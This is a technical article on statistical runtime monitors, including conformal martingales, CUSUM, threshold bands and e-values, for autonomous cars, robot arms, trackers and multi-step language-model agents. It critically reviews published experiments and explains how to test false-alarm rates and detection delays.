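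Adding the payoffs of the bets instead of multiplying them is safe under any dependence. The monitor adds up the payoffs and divides the total by the planned number of steps. When nothing has changed, the final result averages 1. The result can only grow during the episode, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. However, it can never exceed the largest single payoff. With the power bet, reaching 100 would require about 40,000 nominal episodes for comparison, even if every step were stranger than all of them.

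A more practical approach scores a whole episode using time-matched ranks. The engineer ranks each step against one set of nominal episodes, averages the ranks over the episode, and compares that average with the averages of other nominal episodes. The monitor then bets once per episode with the usual guarantee.

### Scoring prediction errors

Another approach is to predict each observation from the previous ones and score the error. If the predictor captures all the normal dependence, the errors are independent and the guarantee holds. The monitor can then bet on every frame.

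Suppose each nominal score equals 0.9 times the previous score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and a change then raises every score by one standard deviation of the nominal scores. The prediction error is large at the first changed frame, but the predictions then rise too, so later errors are only 0.23 noise standard deviations higher than before the change. With the best constant bet and a large reference set, wealth takes about 160 frames to reach 100. Thinning to every 29th frame, where the correlation falls below 0.05, would take roughly 280 frames. If the frames were independent, it would take about ten.

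Real predictors leave some dependence in their errors. When Han and colleagues scored the errors of the pretrained forecasting models without a filter, the wealth still reached 20 in all 45 runs. When they used the filter but scored forecasts for each distance ahead separately, which removes the overlap, the wealth reached that level in 21 to 90 of the 90 runs, depending on the distance.

The predictor should also stay fixed while the monitor runs. In the same study, the filter learned to correct a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors returned to normal. An e-detector monitoring the fixed models' errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while one monitoring the filter's errors raised none in that time. Neither version had a valid guarantee, because some dependence remained.

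If a good simulator exists, it can supply the predictions. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) describes a monitor that simulates several possible outcomes of the action the machine has just taken. A scoring function is used to pick out the real outcome from the simulated ones. If the simulator is exact, the scoring function can do no better than chance, even when the controller reacts to the full history. The guarantee is anytime-valid and does not need exchangeable frames. With 19 simulated outcomes, a bet can multiply the wealth by at most 20, so an alarm at 100 takes at least two steps. The simulations must use the machine's actual action, since random actions lead to false alarms. The monitor also treats any error in the simulator as a change, including errors present from the start.

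### Short windows and CODiT

Some monitors use only the latest few frames, as Cai and Koutsoukos's did in some of the braking tests. The window limits how long a brief disturbance affects the monitor, but it does not make the frames inside it independent. A betting monitor with a short window is therefore a heuristic, and the engineer has to set its threshold from recordings.

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) instead scores each window of 16 successive frames as a whole. It either leaves the frames alone or changes their order or speed, for example by reversing them. A neural network trained on normal driving predicts which change, if any, was made, and its error is the score. This score can reveal a camera stuck on one image, even though each frame looks normal by itself. To make the reference windows independent, CODiT takes only one from each recorded drive. It repeats the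 transformation and scoring up to 20 times per window in the driving tests and combines the p-values with Fisher's method.

The stated guarantee limits the false-alarm probability for one window. Extending it to a sequence of windows would require a new calibration set for each, which Kaur and colleagues consider impractical, so they reuse the same sets. Even for one window, the proof has the same weakness as the ten draws per frame in Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor, because all 20 p-values are computed from the same 16 frames. In the extreme case where all 20 are equal, a common value of 0.2 gives a combined p-value below 0.01, even though one nominal window in five would be at least this unusual. However, the average false-alarm rate matched its target in a check with five p-values per window and a larger calibration set.

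CODiT was good at separating normal from abnormal driving. In CARLA, it rated an abnormal window as stranger than a normal one 99.7 per cent of the time for fog, 96.7 per cent for snow and 98.9 per cent for night. The monitor by Cai and Koutsoukos scored between 51 and 53 per cent on the same tests. With a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of normal windows, CODiT's average delay was at most 1.4 windows. At 20 windows a second, however, that threshold would produce an average of one false flag every second. On real videos of skidding cars, CODiT scored 90.8 per cent with five ways of altering the frames and 85 to 88 per cent with three. On sensor data from people walking, it scored 86.7 per cent at separating patients with neurological diseases from healthy people, compared with 76.2 per cent for a simpler method.

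Its successor, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), combines the p-values of overlapping windows into one decision about a whole recording. It merges them with functions, such as arithmetic and geometric means, that can allow for dependence. For example, twice the arithmetic mean of any set of valid p-values is a valid p-value. Ten copies of 0.04 then give 0.08, which does not warrant an alarm. But ten independent values of 0.04 also give 0.08, so a long run of moderately unusual windows never adds up to strong evidence.

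Several of the same researchers later moved away from detecting unusual inputs. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a car will soon collide and uses adaptive conformal prediction to put an error margin around the forecast. The method widens the margin after each miss and narrows it otherwise, so it needs no assumption about the data. Its guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses and does not limit the probability of a false alarm on a particular drive. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.01, the share of misses could be as high as 13 per cent after 1,200 predictions, but would be within 0.14 percentage points of the target after 72,000.

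### Replaying recordings in shuffled order

Before relying on any of these remedies, an engineer can replay nominal recordings through the complete monitor, once in time order and once with the frames shuffled. Shuffling makes the frames exchangeable, so the guarantee should hold in the shuffled run. Differences between the two runs show how much frame order affects the monitor.

| Wealth in time order | Wealth in shuffled order | Likely explanation |
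|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No dependence that these bets can exploit |
| High | Low | Correlated frames, phases of the task or drift during the recording |
| High | High | A score that changes during the run, a reused reference set or a programming error |

The engineer should shuffle the frames before computing the scores. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs, even on shuffled data, when the filter's noise estimate was still settling, but in only 1 of 60 when the estimate was held fixed. Shuffling the finished scores would have hidden the effect of the unsettled estimate. For scores that need several frames in order, such as CODiT's, the engineer can shuffle whole windows or episodes instead.

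Shuffling whole episodes, with the frames inside each kept in order, also helps to find the cause. If the wealth remains high, the problem lies within the episodes, and if it falls, conditions probably drifted between episodes. The same replay can test a thinning interval, which the engineer can lengthen until the thinned recordings behave like shuffled ones of equal length. The final check is best made on recordings not used to choose the interval.

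The engineer should also note the highest CUSUM value, since a long decline in wealth can hide bursts like those from the gripping arm. Each recording has only one original time order, however many times it is shuffled, so the check needs many separate recordings. With 95 per cent confidence, 60 recordings without a false alarm rule out only a false-alarm probability above about 5 per cent per recording.

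## Testing a monitor before use: emergency braking and steering in simulation

Replaying nominal recordings shows how often a monitor raises false alarms, but to measure how quickly it detects a real change, an engineer needs a simulator that can produce changes on demand. Cai and Koutsoukos ran such a test on the braking car in 2020, in an early study applying conformal martingales and CUSUM to autonomous driving. Their detectors did well, but the test was too small and too closely tied to the detectors' tuning to establish a false-alarm rate.

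### Two detectors for the braking car

Both detectors rank scores against the same 2,040 calibration images and combine p-values with the simple mixture. The autoencoder detector takes all its p-values from the current frame. At each frame, it

1. draws $N$ reconstructions of the image and computes a p-value for each,
2. combines these p-values into a mixture wealth $M_t$,
3. updates a running sum, $S_t = \max(0,\, S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$,
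4. raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold τ.

Subtracting δ keeps mildly odd frames from adding up. With $N = 10$ and $\delta = 6$, a frame whose ten p-values are all 0.1 lowers the sum by 2.4, and one whose p-values are all 0.05 raises it by 1.7. If all ten equal 1/2,040, the smallest value above zero, the frame adds about 38, and five such frames in a row push the sum past a threshold of 156.

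The deep SVDD detector computes only one p-value per frame. It applies the mixture to the p-values from the latest $N$ frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the resulting wealth exceeds τ. It keeps no running sum, because the window already covers several frames.

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 braking episodes. The rain setting started between 0 and 10, began to rise after 10 to 30 frames, and climbed by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame until between frames 90 and 110. It stayed within the training range, which ends at 20, in 108 nominal episodes and went beyond it in the other 92. Since the rain rose in the nominal episodes too, a detector that reacted to any increase would raise false alarms. They stopped each episode at the first alarm and measured the delay from the frame at which the rain passed 20. They used a simple search over δ and τ to look for settings with an average delay below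 25 frames.

| Detector | N | δ | τ | False alarms in 108 nominal episodes | Mean delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
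| | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

Every setting detected the rain in all 92 episodes. The fastest setting without a false alarm was deep SVDD with a 20-frame window, which took 13.29 frames, or 0.66 seconds. With a five-frame window, raising the threshold τ from 8 to 9 removed one false alarm but added almost six frames of delay.

A delay of 18.65 frames is 0.93 seconds. In the light-rain sample run, the car started 97.56 metres from the obstacle at 97 km/h and took seven seconds to stop. If a car braked in the same way and the rain passed 20 after two seconds, the alarm would come about 35 metres from the obstacle, at about 56 km/h. The car could still brake harder at that point, but the episodes stopped at the alarm, so Cai and Koutsoukos did not test whether another controller would have prevented the collisions.

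### How much the braking results prove

Cai and Koutsoukos found their alarm thresholds by search, so Ville's inequality gives no limit on false alarms here. The detectors were also far from satisfying its assumptions. If the expected value of each frame's wealth had been 1 given the past, the autoencoder detector with τ = 42 would have had an average run length of at least $e^{42}$ frames, or billions of years of driving. Their table lists two false alarms for it in 108 short episodes. This is probably mainly because the p-values from one image are not independent, though p-values of exactly zero may also have contributed.

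The deep SVDD detector has a similar problem with neighbouring frames. If the p-values were independent and uniform, a 20-frame window would have at most a one in 8.9 million chance of exceeding a log-wealth of 16. If the nominal episodes last seven seconds each, they contain roughly 15,000 windows, so the chance of any false alarm would be below 0.2 per cent, but one occurred.

The count of false alarms is therefore the only basis for judging the thresholds, and it was zero in 108 nominal episodes. If the true probability of a false alarm per episode is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{108}$. This falls to 5 per cent at $p = 0.027$, so the 95 per cent upper limit is 2.7 per cent per episode. At seven seconds each, the episodes add up to only about 13 minutes of driving, so zero alarms are compatible with a rate of 14 an hour.

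Even these limits are too favourable, because Cai and Koutsoukos describe no separate episodes for choosing the detector's settings. A setting with a true false-alarm probability of 1 per cent per episode, or about one false alarm every 12 minutes, has a one-in-three chance of producing none in 108 episodes. Trying several such settings and keeping the best will probably yield one with no false alarms in the test. The episodes are also much alike, with one stationary car ahead and one kind of change, so the limits do not cover curves, tunnels or night driving.

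The autoencoder with 20 reconstructions takes 75 milliseconds per frame, which is also too slow for the car. If it skipped the frames it could not process in time and still needed the same number of frames to raise an alarm, its delay would grow from 0.9 to about 1.4 seconds.

### Lines painted on the road

The second experiment used a neural network, trained on 14 hours of human driving, that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from camera images ten times a second. An attacker can lead such a car off its path by painting two black lines on the road. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 episodes of a right turn, varying the lines' position and angle. The car crashed in 69 of them, and the autoencoder monitor raised an alarm in all 105.

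In the other 36 episodes the lines were there, so the alarms were correct about the images, even though the car coped. The experiment's weakness is that it does not count false alarms on unpainted roads. A monitor that always raised an alarm would also have scored 105 out of 105. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests monitors that look for trajectories leading to a collision in CARLA, and one version came close to doing this. It flagged nearly all the unsafe frames, but also at least 95.6 per cent of the safe ones.

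### Later tests on cars, aircraft and vessels

The same group soon returned to the braking car with a network that estimates the distance and uses that estimate to guide its reconstruction of the image. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, first used it to detect images that an attacker had altered. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, then trained it on 15,920 images, with 3,980 more for calibration, and tested it on three kinds of change. They compared the plain reconstruction error with one that gives more weight to pixels that have more influence on the distance estimate. The table shows the results with ten reconstructions per frame.

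| Test | Plain error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 nominal episodes | 0 | 3 |
| Missed: rain setting between 30 and 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Missed: car ahead twice the normal size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Missed: distances of 15 to 45 metres absent from training | 11 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The rain test was easier than in 2020, because the setting skipped the range from 20 to 30, where the change is faintest. The last row is more informative. The road and weather there are ordinary, but the network was never trained on cars at those distances, and the plain score missed more than a fifth of the episodes. Cai and colleagues retrained the network for this test and give no false-alarm count for the retrained version, so the improvement from 11 misses to 2 may have come with more false alarms.

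Weighting led to three false alarms in 50 ordinary episodes, or about one every two minutes if these episodes also lasted about seven seconds. Towards the end of a normal approach, the car ahead fills more of the picture, so more pixels count towards the score and the p-values fall. Ranking each frame only against calibration images taken at a similar distance might help, as ranking within each phase does for a robot's task.

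Cai and colleagues acknowledge that monitors that also use the network's output were not significantly better than those that use only the input. In a longer paper, *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) found a benefit on handwritten digits. With four of the ten digits left out of training, using the output raised the chance that an unknown digit scored higher than a known one from 72 to 88 per cent. Their results on gearbox vibrations were less encouraging. The accuracy of a fault classifier trained at low load fell from 99.1 to 60.5 per cent at high load, but the reconstruction error ranked high-load data as stranger than low-load data only 57 per cent of the time, or 58 per cent with several reconstructions instead of one. Such a small gain is what one would expect if the extra reconstructions mostly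 repeat the same evidence.

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, score images without reconstructing them. An encoder turns each image into 30 latent variables, each with a mean and a spread, and the score measures how far the five most informative ones lie from a standard normal distribution. A mixture martingale over the latest 20 frames feeds a CUSUM with δ = 14 and a threshold of 100, which they chose by looking at false alarms in trial runs.

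The detector's tests in CARLA used five scenes of 260 frames: a nominal one, heavier rain, brighter light, both together, and an unfamiliar road. The average detection delay was 12.6 frames, or about one second at 13 frames a second. The simulated car moved at only 0.5 metres a second, so it covered about half a metre in that time. At 90 km/h it would have covered 24 metres. Computation took 74 milliseconds on one processor core, barely within the 77 milliseconds between frames. It took about 400 milliseconds when the score used all 30 numbers.

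Ramakrishna and colleagues also report an F1 score of 97 per cent. F1 is a common measure that combines missed and falsely flagged frames, but it is hard to interpret for a monitor of this kind because it depends on how long the scenes run. Each changed scene has about 234 frames after the change, and a detector that missed the first 12.6 of them and made no other mistake would score 97 per cent. If the scenes had run for a minute instead of 20 seconds, the same detector would have scored 99 per cent without reacting any faster.

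Tests on real driving images are much smaller. Ramakrishna and colleagues used 30 nominal images from the nuImages dataset and 70 that lacked either traffic or pedestrians. The detector flagged 65 of the 70 and none of the nominal ones. It missed the first five because its window was still filling, a delay of 2.5 seconds at two images a second.

In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) use recorded traffic to monitor a car's forecasts of where other road users will go. Forecast errors in normal traffic fall into a low group and a high group, and the share in the high group ranged from 5.9 to 42.3 per cent across two forecasting models and three datasets. A monitor tuned only on quiet motorways could therefore raise many false alarms in a city. Guo and Su estimate at each step which group the current error belongs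 to and adapt the CUSUM threshold accordingly. Their score is also delayed, because the average error of a three-second forecast can only be computed after the three seconds have passed.

There is less evidence for aircraft and vessels. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of undated slides by Koutsoukos, reports a test on airport images from Boeing. The monitor had been given images of aircraft and ground vehicles but not of people, and an image with a person scored higher than a familiar one about 85 per cent of the time. The slides also show an underwater vehicle losing the pipeline it is inspecting, but give no figures for this example. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) predicts a vessel's next states with one network and scores them with an autoencoder. This method outperformed two simpler ones on most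 vessels under sensor noise, actuator noise and environmental disturbances.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests a monitor for aircraft that land by camera. It first compares the monitor's statistic on nominal images with the distribution that theory predicts. The two match closely, and the same check could be used for any monitor. The detection test is narrower and uses runway points placed 184 metres in front of their true positions. Results for an error that large are a poor guide to how the monitor would handle one of 20 metres.

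Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also study runway detection. They distinguish three kinds of monitoring: looking for unfamiliar inputs, looking for odd behaviour inside the model, and checking that operating conditions are within agreed limits. None of the braking tests includes a check on operating conditions. A rain sensor with a fixed limit might have done as well as either neural network in 2020, so a new test should include one for comparison.

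### A better test

Engineers first divide the recordings into four parts, for training the score, calibrating it, tuning the alarm and running the final test. Each drive or scenario must again stay within one part. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* follows this rule for its calibration data and uses 15,321 test frames from scenarios not used for calibration. The thresholds stay fixed once the final test begins, and an engineer who changes one after seeing the results needs new recordings to repeat the test.

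The nominal part of the final test should be long. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which is 5 per cent when $\lambda T$ is 3.0. The table shows how much replay without a false alarm is needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below a given $\lambda$.

| Highest acceptable rate of false alarms | Replay needed if no alarm occurs | Replay needed if one occurs |
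|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| One a day | 3 days | 4.7 days |
| One every 30 days | 90 days | 142 days |

The engineer must choose the length of the replay beforehand, and the recordings should include the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as real use. Recording enough driving to test for the rarest alarms is impractical with one car, though a fleet of 100 could record 90 days of driving in less than a day. A theoretical guarantee is most valuable for these rare alarms. A few days of replay can check its assumptions, and if they hold, the guarantee makes a longer replay unnecessary.

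Tests should vary the size and timing of the change. In the 2020 tests, the rain setting always passed 20 between about 1.5 and 5.5 seconds into an episode. Later changes would probably not have slowed these two detectors, because one resets at zero and the other uses only recent frames, but they can severely slow a wealth rule. A reasonable plan for the braking car would raise the rain setting to 25, 50 or 100 after a minute, ten minutes or an hour of nominal driving, and run each of the nine combinations 60 times. If a monitor misses no changes in the 60 runs of a combination, its miss probability for that combination is at most 4.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

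*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA can produce different behaviour from the same configuration, so each configuration needs repeated runs. The driving scenarios in that study took about 13 minutes each. At that length, the 540 runs in the plan above would take 117 hours on one simulator, and runs with an hour of nominal driving would take longer. The engineer could reduce the total time by running several simulators in parallel.

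Delay is easy to report misleadingly. Suppose a monitor is tested on ten runs, each containing a change. It raises an alarm before the change in two runs, never raises one in three, and detects the change in the other five after 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 seconds. These five delays average 0.8 seconds. Counting the two early alarms as delays of zero would lower the average to 0.57 seconds, so the monitor would look faster because of its false alarms.

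Bhattacharyya and Ramdas avoid this by recording runs with an early alarm separately and leaving them out of the delay figures. For the remaining runs, they report the share of changes detected and the median delay, counting each miss as a delay equal to the full length of the recording after the change. Counting a miss as an unlimited delay gives the same median whenever the monitor detects more than half of the changes. In the example, two of the ten runs had an early alarm, the monitor detected five of the remaining eight changes, and the median delay was 1.05 seconds. The engineer should also convert the delay into metres at the highest operating speed and compare it with the distance the machine needs to stop.

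The same test should measure computing time on the computer that the machine will carry, and it should include the slowest frames. In the 2021 braking study, the weighted score with 20 reconstructions took a median of 48.0 milliseconds per frame, within the 50-millisecond limit, but the slowest frame took 54.8 milliseconds.

A simulator can hide such overruns. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in CARLA's synchronous mode, each control loop lasts for the planned period or the computing time, whichever is longer. A monitor that needs 75 milliseconds therefore stretches a 50-millisecond loop, whereas on the road it would miss frames. The paper tests slow controllers by holding the previous command for an extra 100 to 200 milliseconds before applying the new one. An engineer can test a monitor similarly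 by dropping the frames it would have missed and delaying each alarm by the longest computing time measured on the real hardware.

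## Deciding between a threshold band and accumulated evidence for robot episodes

The driving monitors processed a continuous stream of frames, whereas a robot arm usually works in short episodes that end in success or failure. Most monitors for learned manipulation policies use threshold bands rather than accumulating evidence. A band works well for detecting whether the current episode is failing. Accumulated evidence is better for detecting changes in the robot's situation over many episodes, and it can also help within an episode if the signs of failure are weak but persistent.

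### Calibrating a band on successful episodes

The simplest version is a constant limit. The engineer takes the highest score from each of $M$ recorded successful episodes and ranks these maxima, as was done earlier with simulated streams. The limit is the maximum ranked $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ from the bottom. With 50 episodes and δ = 5 per cent, this is the second-highest maximum, and a new successful episode under the same conditions crosses it with probability at most 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. This bound requires only whole episodes to be exchangeable, as with betting once per episode.

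Scores often start low and rise during a task, so a constant limit can be too loose at the beginning. Römer and colleagues therefore also use a band that varies with time. They split the successful episodes into two parts and compute the mean score $\mu(t)$ at each step from the first. For each episode in the second part, they find the largest deviation from this mean, divided by a scale $s(t)$. The limit is

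$$\gamma_t = \mu(t) + k\,s(t),$$

where $k$ is a high quantile of these largest deviations. The promise is the same as for the constant limit. A successful episode from the calibration conditions stays below the limit at every step with a probability of about 1 − δ or more. Like time-matched ranking, the band works best when the steps line up across episodes.

Neither version is a martingale. Both compare the current score with a limit and use no evidence from earlier steps unless the score itself covers several steps. The guarantee covers one episode at a time.

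Small calibration sets restrict the choice of δ. A limit of 5 per cent requires at least 19 successful episodes, because with fewer the formula selects a rank higher than the number of episode maxima available. Römer and colleagues had only ten episodes for each of their two real-robot tasks. They average their results over ten values of δ from 1 to 10 per cent, but with ten episodes the constant limit can guarantee only the 10 per cent level.

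The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 50 calibration episodes and δ = 5 per cent, there is a 28 per cent chance that the resulting limit will flag more than 5 per cent of successful episodes.

### How SAFE and FIPER performed

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, adds up each of its two scores, observation novelty and action entropy, over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their limits. They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place and folding a rope into a pretzel. The table shows averages over the five tasks and the ten values of δ.

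| Limit | Guarantee | Failures detected | Successes flagged | Mean alarm time (share of longest episode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Separate quantile at each step | No | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The last row, FIPER's main reported setting, detects the most failures but stops more than a third of the episodes that would have succeeded. It has no guarantee because each step brings a new chance of crossing the limit.

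The other two limits also flagged a far larger share of successes than the average δ of 5.5 per cent, probably mainly because about 70 per cent of the test episodes had altered objects or starting positions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful episodes to train the novelty score and to calibrate its limit, which tends to make the limit too low.

*SAFE* uses the same kind of band with a learned failure score. The score transferred less well to new tasks on a real arm than in simulation. On the arm, with 13 tasks and 60 episodes per task, the chance that a failed episode scored higher than a successful one was 87 per cent on training tasks and 64 per cent on new ones. The bands were computed from familiar tasks, and on three of five benchmarks they flagged more successful episodes on new tasks than they should have.

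*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these scores on a newer policy, π0.5, in 600 simulated episodes. SAFE's score separated failures from successes with 93 per cent accuracy, in the same sense, on tasks used in training and 90 per cent on tasks left out. FIPER's novelty score fell from 87 per cent on the training tasks to 66 per cent on the others, while its action entropy rose from 79 to 84 per cent. SAFE had an advantage because it also trained on 300 failed episodes, while FIPER's scores used none.

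### When a clock looks like early warning

Many test environments end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures run until a time limit. Failed episodes therefore last longer, so a monitor that raises its alarm late in every long episode can appear accurate without detecting anything about the robot. *SAFE* acknowledges that counting steps alone would then give perfect results, and it computes its simulation scores only up to the length of each task's shortest episode for this reason.

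Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured how much this effect can contribute. They replaced FIPER's scores with a clock that only counts steps, and calibrated it in the same way. They then compared the two methods on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On the T-shaped block, the clock scored 97 per cent and FIPER scored 71 per cent. Every failed episode there ran to the limit of 38 steps, so the clock detected all of them, and it flagged only 6 per cent of the successes. FIPER detected 98 per cent of the failures but flagged 56 per cent of the successes.

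The best balanced accuracy that any rule based only on length can reach is

$$\tfrac12(1 + D^+),$$

where $D^+$ is the largest difference, over all steps, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have ended. An engineer can calculate this from episode lengths before building a monitor. It was at least 76 per cent in 21 of the 25 published sets of episodes that Li and colleagues examined. In a controlled test with 816 new episodes of another policy, GR00T N1.7, the clock scored 50.0 per cent when every episode ran for a fixed time and 96.5 per cent when episodes ended at success. Nothing else had changed.

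A long episode is still a sign of trouble, and a robot may use the elapsed time, but the clock's alarm usually comes too late to be useful. The clock never scored significantly above FIPER on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. Comparing monitors at a fixed step, among episodes still running, removes the clock's advantage. At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53 to 67 per cent on the four tasks with enough episodes (guessing would give 50). FIPER's scores therefore carry some early information, but much less than the full-episode figures suggest.

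Scores that accumulate over an episode need this check most. Römer and colleagues found that summing a competing score over all past steps could raise accuracy but delayed the alarm, and they concluded that the summed score detected failures mainly by episode length. SAFE's simpler network also sums its outputs over time. Such a running total is not a martingale, because it can grow in every episode, including successful ones.

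### Failing episodes and changed situations

Robots can fail under normal conditions and succeed under changed ones. In Römer and colleagues' tests under normal conditions, the policies succeeded in 89 per cent of block-sorting episodes, 60 per cent of stacking episodes and 40 per cent of episodes with the T-shaped block. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a vision-language-action policy with altered lighting, camera positions, instructions and other conditions, and it completed 751 of 1,400 episodes. A monitor that detected the change and stopped the robot in every one of those 1,400 episodes would have been wrong to stop it in more than half of them.

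The two questions also need different guarantees. A band with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per episode produces about 10 false alarms in 200 successful episodes, and if the alarms are independent, the chance of having none is less than 1 in 10,000. This may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the arm pause and try again, but such an alarm would be a poor basis for telling a technician that the camera has moved.

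A martingale that bets once per episode can limit the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent, however many episodes follow. A threshold band would need a false-alarm limit of 0.025 per cent per episode to give the same guarantee over 200 episodes, which requires at least 3,999 successful episodes for calibration. However, the martingale does not classify individual episodes, and its alarm may come during a successful episode after a series of slightly unusual ones.

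### The minimum number of observations

A band can raise an alarm at the first abnormal step. A betting monitor that starts with a wealth of 1 needs several, because each bet can raise its wealth only by a limited factor. If that factor is at most $b$, the monitor needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\log b} \right\rceil$$

observations. For α = 5 per cent, wealth has to reach 20. This takes at least five observations if one bet can at most double the wealth, since four doublings give only 16. If a bet can multiply it by at most 1.5, the minimum is eight. Römer and colleagues' chair-pushing episodes lasted eight steps on average, so such a monitor could raise an alarm only as a typical episode ended. When the monitor bets once per episode, the same minimum applies to whole episodes.

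To see when each method is better, suppose a simplified episode has 40 steps and its nominal scores are independent and normally distributed. A constant limit that flags 5 per cent of nominal episodes lies about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. The betting monitor multiplies its wealth by $2p$ at each step, where $p$ is close to 1 for high scores, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

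If the robot drops its object and the score jumps by five standard deviations, the fixed limit has a 98 per cent chance of detecting the jump at the first step, while the betting monitor needs at least five steps. If a slightly loose gripper instead raises every score by one standard deviation, the fixed limit detects the shift in only 59 per cent of episodes, while the betting monitor detects it in almost all of them, after about ten steps on average.

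The example favours betting, because the steps of a real episode are not independent. Two recent methods handle this dependence in different ways.

### Tests that accumulate evidence within a run

Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor programs that follow an object through a video. The null hypothesis is that tracking quality $M_t$, a number between 0 and 1, has an expected value of at least ε at every frame, given everything that happened before. The wealth is

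$$X_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i(\epsilon - M_i)\bigr),$$

where the monitor chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/(2\epsilon)$ from past frames. Frames do not have to be exchangeable or independent, because the hypothesis already conditions on the past. The largest possible factor is 1.5, so with α = 10 per cent and a threshold of 10, an alarm takes at least six frames.

The main test measured quality by how well the tracker's box overlapped a hand-drawn one. It ran two trackers on 50 videos from each of four benchmarks, and repeated every video 50 times with added noise. The false-alarm rate was at most 10 per cent in every combination. The average delay was 0.9 to 1.5 seconds on the OTB-100 benchmark and 3.4 to 5.9 seconds on LaSOT, where objects tend to move more slowly.

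These results are weak evidence about a working robot, which has no hand-drawn boxes. Versions that used only the tracker's own confidence were less stable, and in one example a tracker lost a sheep while its peak confidence stayed high and the monitor raised no alarm. The benchmarks also lacked labels for the moment of failure, so Monroy Muñoz and colleagues defined it as the start of a sustained drop in the same quality measure that the monitor used. They also smoothed the measure over time. One bad frame can then keep the smoothed value below ε for several frames, so adequate quality in the raw measure is no longer enough for the guarantee to hold.

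Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, monitor language-model agents that solve problems in several steps. After each step, a separate model called a verifier scores the work so far. The null hypothesis is that the run will end with a correct answer, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. The ideal evidence is the ratio

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \dots, S_t)},$$

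where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probability densities of the scores in failed and successful runs. If both were known, $M_t$ would be a martingale under the null hypothesis, even with dependent scores, and $1/\alpha$ would be a valid threshold.

In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier that predicts success from the scores so far. Suppose 60 per cent of runs succeed, but the classifier gives the current one a 20 per cent chance of success. The odds of failure are 4 to 1 instead of the usual 2 to 3, so $M_t$ is 6. An estimated ratio is not exactly a martingale, so they set the threshold from the highest $M_t$ in each of a separate set of successful runs, rather than using $1/\alpha$.

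The method therefore combines the two approaches by placing a constant limit on accumulated evidence. Its guarantee is stricter than that of an ordinary band. The engineer chooses an acceptable probability δ that the calibration set is misleading, and otherwise the false-alarm rate is at most α. With α and δ both at 5 per cent, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, compared with 19 for the ordinary limit. Setting α to 4 per cent and δ to 1 per cent keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 5 per cent, but requires 113 runs.

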